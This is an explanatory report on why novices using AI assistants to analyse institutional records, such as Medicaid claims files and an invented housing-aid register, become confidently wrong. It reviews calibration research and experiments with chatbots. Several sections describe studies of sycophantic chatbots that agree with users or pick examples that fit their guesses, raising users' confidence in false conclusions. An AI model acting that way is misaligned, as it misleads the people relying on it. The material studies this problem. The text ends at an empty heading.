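# Confident Wrong Inferences When Novices Use AI Assistants on Institutional Records

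## Institutional records and the ways a newcomer misreads them

Institutional records, which statisticians also call administrative data, are data that an organisation collects to run its operations, such as the payments it makes, the claims it settles, the people it registers and the grants it awards. Researchers, journalists, auditors and ordinary citizens also use these records for their own purposes. Many now do so with an AI assistant, a system built on a large language model that answers questions, writes and runs analyses, or classifies records on request. An assistant can turn a plain question into a finished table within minutes, but the person who asked may not understand the records behind the table and may still feel sure of what it shows.

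Some public agencies invite newcomers to use their records. In April 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that oversees public health insurance for older people (Medicare) and people on low incomes (Medicaid), announced seven public files of payments to health providers. CMS's *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026) gives the aim as "public engagement in identifying and preventing fraud, waste, and abuse". The Rural Health Information Hub's *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026) summarises a July notice that added files on Medicaid drug spending and provider enrolment.

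### From an event to a row in a file

The statistician David Hand, in *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018), calls such records "data exhaust", meaning what is left after an organisation has used the data to run itself. A row starts with an event, such as a tenant falling behind on rent or a patient seeing a doctor. A rule determines whether the event is recorded and how it is classified. A clerk or a computer system gives it a code and fills in the required fields. Later someone may correct, cancel or replace the entry. Finally, a technician draws an extract from the records, and the analyst opens only that extract.

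Problems can arise at any of these points. Hand notes that if a government changes the test for unemployment benefit, a series built on benefit records can show a break that reflects the new definition. Clerks also fill in the fields their work depends on more carefully than the rest. In one bank project Hand describes, staff at first recorded whether customers owned or rented their homes in only a small percentage of cases, because the answer didn't affect daily operations, even though it predicted loan defaults rather well. Extraction can also drop records. *Thirty-three myths and misconceptions about population data* (Christen and Schnell, 2023) recounts how England missed 15,841 positive COVID-19 cases in 2020 because staff logged them in an old spreadsheet format limited to 65,536 rows.

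Even a sound extract reflects choices about which records to keep and what to change in them. According to CMS's *9010 Production of TAF RIF*, the agency prepares Medicaid claims for researchers by grouping each claim with its later adjustments, keeping one final record per group, dropping claims that a state voided or fully denied, and blanking out invalid values. A claim with three rows in a state's submission may therefore have one row in the research file, or none.

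A codebook explains what each field, code and row means. A typical entry is the *claim adjustment code* from ResDAC, a centre that helps researchers use US Medicaid files. In it, 0 marks an original claim, 1 a void or reversal, and 4 a replacement, with codes running up to 6. An analyst who reads it learns what a 1 means, but still has to find out whether to count the dollar amount on that row as positive, negative or zero. Christen and Schnell warn that codebooks can also be missing, out of date or incomplete. *Talking datasets* (2019), a study of how people make sense of data, concluded that readers in any field need codebooks, and that the people who produce data need them too when they return to their own files.

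Readers fill gaps in the documentation with domain assumptions. A domain assumption is a belief about how the records came to be, or what they mean, that a conclusion depends on but that can't be settled from the data alone. Examples are "each row is one payment" and "a blank means no".

### Recurring traps

A handful of these assumptions fail again and again.

- What one row stands for: a person who forgot an old registration and signed up again has two rows, so a count of rows overstates the number of people.
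- Default and missing values: a clerk who does not know a patient's birthday enters 1 January, and an age of 999 means "unknown".
- Codes that vary by place: the same Medicaid procedure code can cover 15 minutes of care in one state and 24 hours in another, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people.
- Reversals and corrections: a cancelled payment stays in the file as an extra row.
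- Who is left out: a bank's repayment file holds only the people whom the bank chose to lend to, which makes it a poor guide to everyone who applied.
- Stale status fields: German social security staff enter a person's education when they create the record and do not regularly update it, so a highly trained professional may still appear with a pupil's schooling.
- Matching across files: if clerks misspell foreign names more often, a program that matches on names will lose those people more often, as ADR UK's *understanding data linkage* points out.

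Nobody seems to have counted how often people fall into each trap. Christen and Schnell searched for published accounts, found few, and drew much of their catalogue from decades of their own work with such databases, so it is good evidence that the traps exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Hand observes that most of the unusual structures in large data sets come from data errors, which matters a great deal when looking for fraud. A newcomer who sorts a file by size and looks at the top is searching exactly where the errors collect. Hand grants that a few bad rows may not move a city-wide average. But a few rows can decide the answer when people use these records to study a small group or accuse a single person or organization.

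A single file can mislead a newcomer in several ways. In February 2026 the US health department (HHS) released a file of more than 227 million rows showing Medicaid spending by provider, procedure and month. Its entry in HHS's *Dataset Catalog* is two sentences long. KFF, a health policy research organisation, describes the file's limits at greater length in *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don’t Tell Us* (2026). A "provider" in the file may be one person or an entire state health department, and 10 of the 20 largest were government agencies. Personal care looked like the biggest item of spending, partly because the file leaves out institutional care, including the hospital care that makes up 37% of Medicaid spending. For 2024, CMS rated the relevant spending totals from six states as unusable, and KFF could not tell whether the public file included them. HFMA's *DOGE releases (then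 removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight (updated)* (2026) adds that the publishers had suppressed every row with fewer than 12 claims and that the 2024 figures appeared to decline towards the end of the year, which a newcomer could easily mistake for a fall in spending. The department took the file offline within weeks to "make improvements", and CMS's April notice listed it again.

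### An invented example: the housing-aid register

This example uses an invented city and register. The city pays each household at most $900 a month in emergency housing aid. A newcomer wants to know which households received more than the limit in March. One household has three entries. The first three columns below are from the register, and the fourth shows what happened.

| Date | Amount | Code | What happened |
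|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $900 | P | The city paid the landlord |
| 10 March | $900 | R | The bank returned the money, and the city reversed the payment |
| 12 March | $900 | P | The city reissued the payment to the right account |

The household received $900, the most the rules allow. The second of the three $900 entries is coded R, for reversal. This system stores reversals as positive amounts, so only the code shows that the entry should be subtracted (900 − 900 + 900 = 900). A newcomer who adds all three amounts gets $2,700, three times the limit.

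Across the city, the same query flags 600 households, but only 15 remain after the analyst nets out the reversals. The other 585, or 97.5% of the list, did nothing wrong, and publishing the list would have accused them falsely. The remaining 15 are not proven cases either. A reversal may have posted in April, or a caseworker may have granted an exception and noted it only on paper, so someone has to read those case files.

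An assumption check, a step that tests or sources a domain assumption, would help here. Checking the arithmetic would not, because a colleague who reran the query would get 600 again, as would a second programmer who started from scratch with the same belief about R. The newcomer could look up R in the codebook. Failing that, a query can separate the two explanations. If R marks a reversal, nearly every R row should follow an earlier payment of the same amount to the same household, whereas ordinary payments would often stand alone. The query takes perhaps five minutes, but only someone who doubts the first reading will think to run it.

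Real files work much like this one. CMS's instruction to states, *Populating T-MSIS Claims File Data Elements on Void/Reversal/Cancel Records* (2020, updated March 2026), includes a claim billed at $1,000, corrected to $100, and then voided. The void row repeats the $100 as a positive billed amount, so summing the billed column gives $1,200 for a claim that no longer stands. The amounts paid on a void row should be zero, but CMS acknowledges that some states don't follow the requirements and that states fill these fields in different ways. An analyst who learns the convention from one state's rows can confidently apply it to another state's, where it is wrong. People have misread real government records in similar ways with no AI assistant known to be involved.

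### Two kinds of novice

"Novice" can mean two kinds of people, and studies tend to recruit one or the other. A domain novice is new to the institution and its records, whatever their technical skill. For example, a data scientist in her first week at the housing office can read every line of the query but doesn't know what R means. A technical novice cannot check code or statistics, however well they know the domain. A caseworker with twenty years in the same office knows what R means but cannot see that the assistant's code added the rows marked R instead of subtracting them. A member of the public who downloads the register may be both.

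An assistant lowers the technical barrier far more obviously than the barrier of domain knowledge. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on data science practice, raises the worry that an analyst can quickly generate a working query without understanding the underlying data model. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it identifies the case that matters most here. Writing the query by hand at least forced the analyst to look at the columns. Domain experience does seem to help, since *Searching Data* (2017), a review of how researchers find and reuse data, reports that more experienced researchers manage more easily with limited documentation.

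The distinction determines how widely a finding applies. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals with varying data-science skill an AI agent and asked them to model which employees leave a company, using data with no column showing who had left. In 11 of the 20 notebooks, participants used the same variables to invent the missing column and then to predict it, a circular procedure that produces high but meaningless accuracy. This is close to a study of technical novices, because the written brief told everyone about the missing column. It shows people failing to account for a limitation they had been told about. The study did not test whether they would have discovered an unstated limitation, such as the meaning of R, which is harder.

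### Wrong, sure and overconfident

Overconfidence is the amount by which a person's stated confidence, or their estimate of their own score, exceeds their actual accuracy. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard test, which is that 60% of the answers a person holds with 60% confidence should be correct. For example, a well-calibrated analyst who is 60% sure of each of 20 answers about the housing register would get about 12 right.

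| Analyst | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 10 of 20 (50%) | None |
| Ben | 95% | 19 of 20 (95%) | None |
| Chloe | 90% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points |

Only Chloe is overconfident. Ana is often wrong, but her confidence is suitably low, and Ben's high confidence matches his accuracy. Being wrong, being sure and being overconfident are different outcomes, and an assistant could change one without changing the others. Showing overconfidence takes many answers, since one in ten answers held with 90% confidence should be wrong. Even over many answers, average confidence can match accuracy when confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. For example, an analyst who gets 8 of 10 right when certain and 8 of 10 right when only 60% sure has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80%.

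In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), 86 American students diagnosed hypothetical patients without AI. Some studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes and then gave it back, some kept the sheet throughout, and some never had one. The five-minute group was the most overconfident, by 16 points more than the group with no sheet. More than half of that difference (9 points) came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence, which is a good reason to report accuracy and confidence separately. In a second experiment, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but the five-minute group was still the most overconfident and was also the least likely to ask for more information about the patient. These were diagnostic tasks, so the findings apply to institutional records only by analogy, but a newcomer who has skimmed a register for an hour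 seems to be in a similar position to the five-minute group. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) found a similar pattern across six studies. Beginners became overconfident only after a few learning experiences, based on error-filled theories about the task.

An experiment that tested newcomers only on traps like code R would make almost any of them look overconfident, with or without AI help. Winman and colleagues explain that some researchers attribute overconfidence partly to experimenters picking tricky questions. These researchers argue that it often shrinks or disappears when the questions are a fair sample of what people meet in ordinary life.

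The useful comparison is between the same person working on the same records with and without an assistant, to see whether the assistant widens or narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap can widen even when answers improve. Someone who is 60% sure and 50% right alone, and 90% sure and 70% right with an assistant, has gained 20 points of accuracy, but the gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. She may also check less because she feels sure or through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking. Only a study that measures both confidence and accuracy, with and without the assistant, can show directly how the gap changes.

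## Why an assistant could raise or lower a novice's confidence

An answer drawn from institutional records can be wrong because someone computed it badly or misread what the records mean. An assistant may fix the first problem but not the second. Whether it widens or narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy depends partly on which mistakes it removes and partly on how its answers make people feel about what they know.

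### A simple model

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a conclusion is right only if the computation and the domain assumptions are both right. The computation is right with probability c, and the assumptions with probability a. If the two are independent, so that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the other right, then accuracy = c × a.

| Who does the analysis | c | a | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
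|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer alone | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| With an assistant that only computes better | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.85 | 0.375 |
| With an assistant that also corrects assumptions | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

An assistant that is better only at computing raises the newcomer's accuracy by 17.5 points and confidence by 35 points, so the newcomer is right more often but also more overconfident.

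This will tend to happen whenever people judge an answer by how well the computation went. In the extreme case, a person's confidence equals c. Her accuracy is c × a, so her overconfidence is c − (c × a), or c × (1 − a). As long as a stays the same, her overconfidence grows as c improves. In the housing-aid example, a query can add up all three $900 rows without error and still give the wrong total.

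*Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, an online experiment from 2008, found a similar effect with web search. Searching corrected 161 wrong answers and changed 47 right ones to wrong, but the share of wrong answers that people held confidently rose from 55.3% before searching to 82.0% afterwards. People chose from verbal confidence levels rather than giving percentages, so these figures can't be converted into an overconfidence score.

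For a newcomer working alone, right assumptions and right computations probably tend to occur together, rather than independently as the model assumes. Someone who knows that R marks a reversal also knows that a total of $2,700 looks odd, which gives them a way to catch a broken query. In the extreme case, the newcomer's unaided accuracy would be 0.50 instead of 0.30, which leaves no overconfidence. Dependence makes little difference when c is 0.95, because accuracy must then lie between 0.45 and 0.50. So if right assumptions and right computations do tend to occur together, the model understates how much a computing assistant widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

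The model also leaves out wrong queries that happen to return the right answer. A query that mistakenly took each household's largest row instead of its total would return the correct $900 for the household in the example. The value of a may also change when newcomers start using an assistant. It could fall if they stop looking at the columns because they no longer write the query. With c at 0.95, a would have to fall from 0.50 to below about 0.32 before the assistant made answers worse overall.

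### What can raise confidence

Fluency is one way an assistant could raise a novice's confidence, because people tend to think an answer that reads easily is likely to be true. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, but the finding is about how people read.

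Newer evidence is more mixed. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems with an assistant that got half of them right. In a statistical analysis, seeing the model's reasoning was linked to people overestimating their scores through how appealing they found the interaction, not through trust, which fits a fluency account. But people who saw only the answer estimated their scores at 7.9 out of 10, about the same as people who also saw the reasoning, so the extra text doesn't seem to have raised estimates by itself.

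An assistant's fluency does not indicate whether what it writes about institutional records is accurate. It can write an incorrect figure, as in "this household received $2,700 in March," as smoothly as the correct one.

People who search the internet for explanations also mistake access to information for their own understanding of it, as *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) found across nine experiments. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect. Participants who searched rated their own ability to explain things higher than those who read the same explanations without searching did, so the content alone can't account for the effect.

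*Overconfidence without Understanding* describes a similar, small study of 102 university students. One group asked a version of ChatGPT for explanations, one received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. The ChatGPT group had the largest gap between how well students expected to explain the answers and how they later rated their explanations. It also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that received the texts directly.

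*Too humble for words* reviews evidence that people rate their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher after hearing that experts understand it. Similarly, a newcomer who knows that the housing office understands code R, or that the assistant will explain it on request, may feel that she more or less understands it already. *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) names a related error, taking AI-assisted work as proof of one's own competence, though its argument is conceptual.

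Forgetting which inferences came from the assistant may also make a novice more confident in them. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people used AI and later misremembered which ideas and texts were theirs and which came from the AI. A novice who forgets that "R is a repeat payment" was the assistant's guess has little reason to look it up.

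An assistant can also make people more willing to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about film details that the assistant nearly always got wrong. In the first of their five experiments, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of questions because they did not know enough. People who could consult it declined on 6%. The researchers suggest that people may trust the assistant, that having an answer available may make committing to one feel less risky, or that the assistant's fluency may cut off the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

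The c × a model leaves out this mechanism because it covers only the questions that people answer. Suppose a newcomer faces 200 questions about the housing register. Alone, she answers 120 and gets 84 wrong. With the assistant that only computes better, she answers all 200 and gets 105 wrong. Her accuracy on the questions she answers rises from 30% to 47.5%, but she makes 21 more false statements about the city's tenants.

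### Agreement as biased evidence

The remaining mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user appears to believe, often at the expense of the truth. Cheng (2025) reports two studies of personal disputes in which agreeable AI replies made people more certain that they were in the right. Users may invite agreement without noticing. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a conceptual review, argues that people ask leading questions and stop once they get a coherent answer. For example, "Why did these 600 households get too much?" is a leading question because it assumes that they did.

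Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Their user is a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. She has seen some initial data, d₀, and holds each possible hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis h* in line with those probabilities and tells the assistant, which replies with a new example, d₁. She then updates:

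p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The user shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made the new example likely. If the examples come from the real process, repeated updating leads her to the hypothesis that best matches it. A sycophantic assistant draws its example from p(d | h*), the distribution one would expect if her guess, h*, were true. She doesn't know this and treats the example as independent evidence. Averaged over the guesses users might make and the examples they might see, belief in each hypothesis stays at p(h | d₀), so users as a group learn nothing. Each user still grows steadily surer of her own guess, because she keeps receiving examples that suit it.

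Code R provides an example of the arithmetic, again with invented numbers. Suppose 100 newcomers think R is equally likely to mark an extra payment or a reversal, and half of them guess each way. Each then sees one household with an R row. If R marked an extra payment, the row would stand alone in 80% of households and follow an equal payment in 20%. If R marks a reversal, as it actually does, the row follows an equal payment in 80% of households and stands alone in 20%, because some reversed payments date from February and fall outside the March extract. Either kind of row makes one reading four times as likely as the other, so every newcomer ends up 80% sure of one of the two readings.

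| What each newcomer sees | Favour the right reading | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | None |
| A household picked at random | 80% | 80% | None |
| A household picked to suit the guess | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

The assistant in the last row of the table has shown people only genuine households. After three examples that all support the same conclusion, a newcomer would be more than 98% sure of it.

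Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a Bayesian user and a chatbot that agreed with her to varying degrees. They counted how often she became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened less often when the chatbot was limited to true facts, or when the user was warned that it tended to agree with her, but neither measure eliminated it. Carefully selected true facts misled the warned user more than fabrications did, probably because the selection is harder to detect. The study had no human participants, but it suggests that an assistant's use of only real rows is a weak defence of its analysis.

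Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people, using a version of a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. It is easy to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants typed a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. For someone who had guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14.

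| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

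The default chatbot did much worse than random sequences, by a margin far too large to be chance. The evidence for the other differences in discovery is weaker. Chance could easily explain the difference between 8.4% and 14.1%, and the default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one by a margin that was barely significant in a one-sided test. Dropout was also uneven, as 16.1% of the random-sequence group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group that saw confirming sequences. Every group had a chatbot, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have done better alone. The task was also a five-minute puzzle with no codebook to consult. The mechanism still applies to institutional records, because it requires only a user with a guess and an assistant that picks the examples.

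### What can lower confidence

Among people who never found the rule in that puzzle, confidence fell by 15.8 points when the chatbot contradicted their guesses and rose by 10.5 points when it confirmed them. Contradiction made these people more aware that they didn't know the answer.

Contradicting people doesn't always make them less confident. Marcoccia and colleagues note that advice at odds with a person's tentative answer normally makes the person less sure, but their film assistant's wrong answers left people more confident. This may be because the puzzle chatbot gave people an awkward example to explain, while the film assistant gave them a finished answer to adopt. If so, an assistant that simply states "R is a reversal" could replace one unexamined belief with another. Showing the newcomer an R row that follows a payment of the same amount and asking what might explain it would be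 more likely to produce doubt.

Offering rival explanations should have a similar effect. If the assistant tells a newcomer that R could mean a repeat payment or a reversal, she can no longer treat the first reading as the only one, and she has something specific to test.

Domain facts can raise or lower a novice's confidence. A codebook entry for R should make a novice less sure of the $2,700 total and more sure of the $900 one. In the c × a model, the assistant that corrects assumptions leaves people slightly less confident than the one that only computes (0.80 against 0.85), but the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows almost entirely because accuracy rises.

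General warnings look less promising. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students how well they understood ChatGPT. Ratings fell among students who then had to explain step by step how it works, but rose among those who instead read a university message warning against handing in AI-written text. That message was about cheating and unreliable sources, so the study didn't test warnings about data. Still, the students who became less sure had run into a gap in their own knowledge. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports a similar result from two experiments, in which a hard quiz that showed the correct answers led people to lower their estimates of what they knew.

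An assistant can also express uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This helps only if that confidence is low where the model is likely to be wrong. If the model has high confidence that R means a payment, its answer will sound sure even if R means something else.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and Koch's alternative

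People often say that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how they compared with others, while people who did well slightly underestimated themselves. Their explanation was that doing a task well and recognising good work take the same skills. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who had watched explainer videos, and a demanding follow-up task brought their self-ratings closer to their actual knowledge. Researchers still debate how to measure and interpret the effect.

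Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that the popular summary, in which AI steepens a single curve relating skill to confidence, is too coarse. In the experiments Koch relies on most, people solved logic problems with a language model. Their scores improved, but they still overestimated them, and the usual difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrank or vanished. If the popular summary were right, AI should have increased overestimation most among the weakest performers.

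Koch's alternative is "metacognitive decoupling", in which a person's output, understanding, self-assessment, and the accuracy of that self-assessment no longer rise and fall together. AI improves output far more than understanding. People judge themselves by the output, so the accuracy of their self-assessment stagnates or gets worse. Koch doesn't expect this to happen to everyone, and people with some independent signal of their competence, such as domain expertise or outside feedback, should be less affected.

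This is a synthesis of other people's studies, and Koch concedes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks. It does fit the housing example well, since a neat list of 600 households looks like expert work whether or not its author knows what R means. But the flattened difference between weak and strong performers may not carry over to institutional records, because a register, unlike a logic problem, doesn't give users everything they need. If a newcomer and an experienced caseworker both use an assistant with c at 0.95, and a is 0.50 for the newcomer and 0.90 for the caseworker, their accuracy (a × c) is 47.5% and 85.5%. If both feel 85% sure, the newcomer is overconfident by 37.5 points and the caseworker is not overconfident, so the weaker performer is again the more overconfident one.

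An assistant can give a novice the right reading of a record without her learning why it is right. Her answer will be correct, but she may be no better prepared to read the next record. Koch therefore predicts that people who use systems built only to finish the task will perform worse once they have to work without them.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

All the confidence-raising mechanisms predict that a newcomer will feel surer with an assistant, so simply comparing people with and without an assistant can't distinguish between the mechanisms. But each predicts a different response to a particular change in the set-up.

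| Mechanism | What to change | Expected result if the mechanism matters |
|---|---|---|
| Better computation alone | Mix questions that need only arithmetic with questions that turn on a code such as R | The gap widens mainly on questions about codes |
| Fluency | Give the same answer in polished and in clumsy prose | Polish raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike |
| Borrowed knowledge | Let some people ask for a text and hand it to others, then remove the assistant | Those who asked rate their own knowledge higher |
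| Lower threshold for answering | Allow "I don't know" and vary whether any answer is on screen | People decline less often when an answer is there |
| Agreement | Let the assistant pick example rows for some users and draw them at random for others | Picked rows raise confidence in whatever the user guessed first |

To test for agreement, researchers need people to write down their reading of the records before the assistant replies. Otherwise they can't tell whether the assistant reinforced a belief or supplied it. People who start with opposite readings of R should drift further apart if agreement is the cause, but converge on whatever the assistant wrote if fluency is the cause.

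The possible reasons for a lower threshold for answering could also be distinguished by telling people that the answer on screen comes from an unreliable source. If the threshold is lower because people trust the assistant, this warning should make them more willing to say "I don't know" again. If it is lower because people find it easier to commit once any answer is available, the warning should make little difference.

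The value of lowering confidence depends on which answers people become less sure of. A useful domain fact should make people less confident in wrong answers but no less confident in right ones. A general warning, if it works at all, would probably lower confidence in both, which could reduce average overconfidence without helping anyone decide which households to check.

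## Experiments that measure confidence with and without AI

In three recent sets of experiments, some people had an AI assistant and others did not, and researchers measured how often people were right and how confident they were. The tasks were logic problems, brain-teasers and questions about films, so none involved institutional records. The assistants' accuracy varied greatly, which seems to explain much of the disagreement between the results.

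In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence on a slider after each problem and estimated their total score at the end. The researchers did not alter ChatGPT's answers. On its own, ChatGPT averaged 13.65 out of 20, or 68%.

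Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled which of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven brain-teasers, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, also GPT-4o, give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People could consult it or ignore it.

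The five film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues involved 3,132 people and an assistant that was nearly always wrong. The experiments after the first replaced live replies with 18 stored ones, three for each of six questions. Two of these seem to match the researchers' answer key, which accepts "green" for a cartoon turtle and "white" for a football kit, so the stored advice was apparently right about 11% of the time.

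The table takes one experiment from each set, choosing one that had a separate no-AI group and measured confidence.

| Task | Assistant right | Accuracy without → with AI | Confidence without → with AI | Overconfidence without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | 68% | 49% → 67% | 68% → 86% | 20 → 19 points |
| Brain-teasers | About 50% | 46% → 51% | 65% → 77% | 20 → 26 points |
| Film questions | About 11% | 28% → 10% | 30% → 76% | 2 → 66 points |

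Confidence is the estimated score for the logic problems, a single overall rating for the brain-teasers, and the average of the ratings after each question for the films, so it's safer to compare figures within a row than between rows. For the brain-teasers, accuracy with AI is the midpoint between accuracy on problems with right advice and accuracy on problems with wrong advice.

Confidence rose in all three experiments, by 12 to 46 points. What happened to overconfidence depended on whether accuracy kept up.

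### Overestimation without AI

The logic problems have become the standard evidence that AI makes people overconfident, partly because of the comparison in the first of two studies. In that study, 246 people using ChatGPT got 12.98 problems right on average and believed they had got 16.50. The study had no group without AI, so the researchers compared these people with 3,543 others who had solved the same problems unaided for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues and averaged 9.45. By that comparison, people's bias towards overestimating themselves was about twice as large with AI.

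The second study, with 452 people, had its own no-AI group. It also offered a bonus for estimating one's score accurately.

| Group | People | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores on these problems, but they overestimated themselves by almost exactly the same amount with and without it. The better of the two comparisons therefore doesn't support the title of HIIT's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

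The slider ratings favor the assistant even more. Based on the published averages, people's confidence in their individual answers was about 85 out of 100 with ChatGPT and 75 without. Confidence was 10 points higher with ChatGPT, while accuracy was 18 points higher, so the gap between the two narrowed on this measure. The comparison has a flaw, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people they recruited to work without AI but only 5 of the 250 who used it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Removing people who rushed probably raised the no-AI group's measured accuracy.

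People in the first study also overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, about four more than it did, and that they would have solved 11.6 without it. About 59% said they relied on it heavily, and roughly three-quarters of all messages were close copies of the problem on the screen. If people mostly passed on ChatGPT's answers, their estimates of their own scores were largely estimates of ChatGPT's. A newcomer who asks an assistant about a housing register may be making the same kind of estimate, with less information to base it on.

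### Following wrong advice

In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 121 people worked without AI and got 45.8% of the brain-teasers right. Another 238 could use the chatbot, and they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong.

Accounts of these experiments quote two figures for how often people followed wrong advice. The 79.8% figure comes from the first experiment alone, and the 73.2% figure pools all three, including people who worked under time pressure or for money. Both figures cover only the problems on which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. People consulted it on just over half of the problems, so in the first experiment they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of the problems where it would have given one if consulted.

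Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people often reach unaided. Someone who would have written "10 cents" anyway still counts as having followed bad advice. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. By that measure, having wrong advice available led to about one more wrong answer in every seven. An experiment on code R could have the same problem. If newcomers already tend to assume that R marks a repeat payment, an assistant that agrees with them will look more influential than it is.

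People with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Confidence was about one point lower for each additional wrong answer the chatbot had been set to give, a difference that chance could explain.

The third experiment collected confidence after every problem and had each person solve one randomly chosen problem without the chatbot. Average confidence was 82.2% with the chatbot and 77.5% without it, regardless of whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with the chatbot, from about 53% to 56%, so overconfidence hardly changed. This comparison is weaker because the same people had the chatbot for the other six problems and may have carried over some of their confidence. But it suggests that using a chatbot that is right half the time does not always produce the six-point increase found in the first experiment.

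### Answering instead of declining

Brain-teasers and logic problems force or at least encourage an answer, while the film questions let people suspend judgement by declining to answer. In the second experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask it for advice declined 3%. The researchers ran this experiment because their live assistant had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in the first one. They used stored replies to avoid that problem, and the effect was slightly larger than in the first experiment.

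People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. If the advice had only led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have left blank, the number of right answers would have stayed the same. Some people must therefore have given the AI's answer instead of one they knew or could have guessed.

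Of the five experiments, only Study 2 also measured confidence. Without money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to their accuracy of 27.6%. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9, but their accuracy was 10.0%. However, people without AI declined only 17% of the questions, far fewer than before. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people to rate their confidence had led them to guess, so they dropped the ratings from the next experiment, and the share declined rose back to 32%. Anyone who wants to measure both confidence and declining in newcomers to a register will face the same problem, since asking people how sure they are may change whether they answer at all.

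### Knowing which answers to doubt

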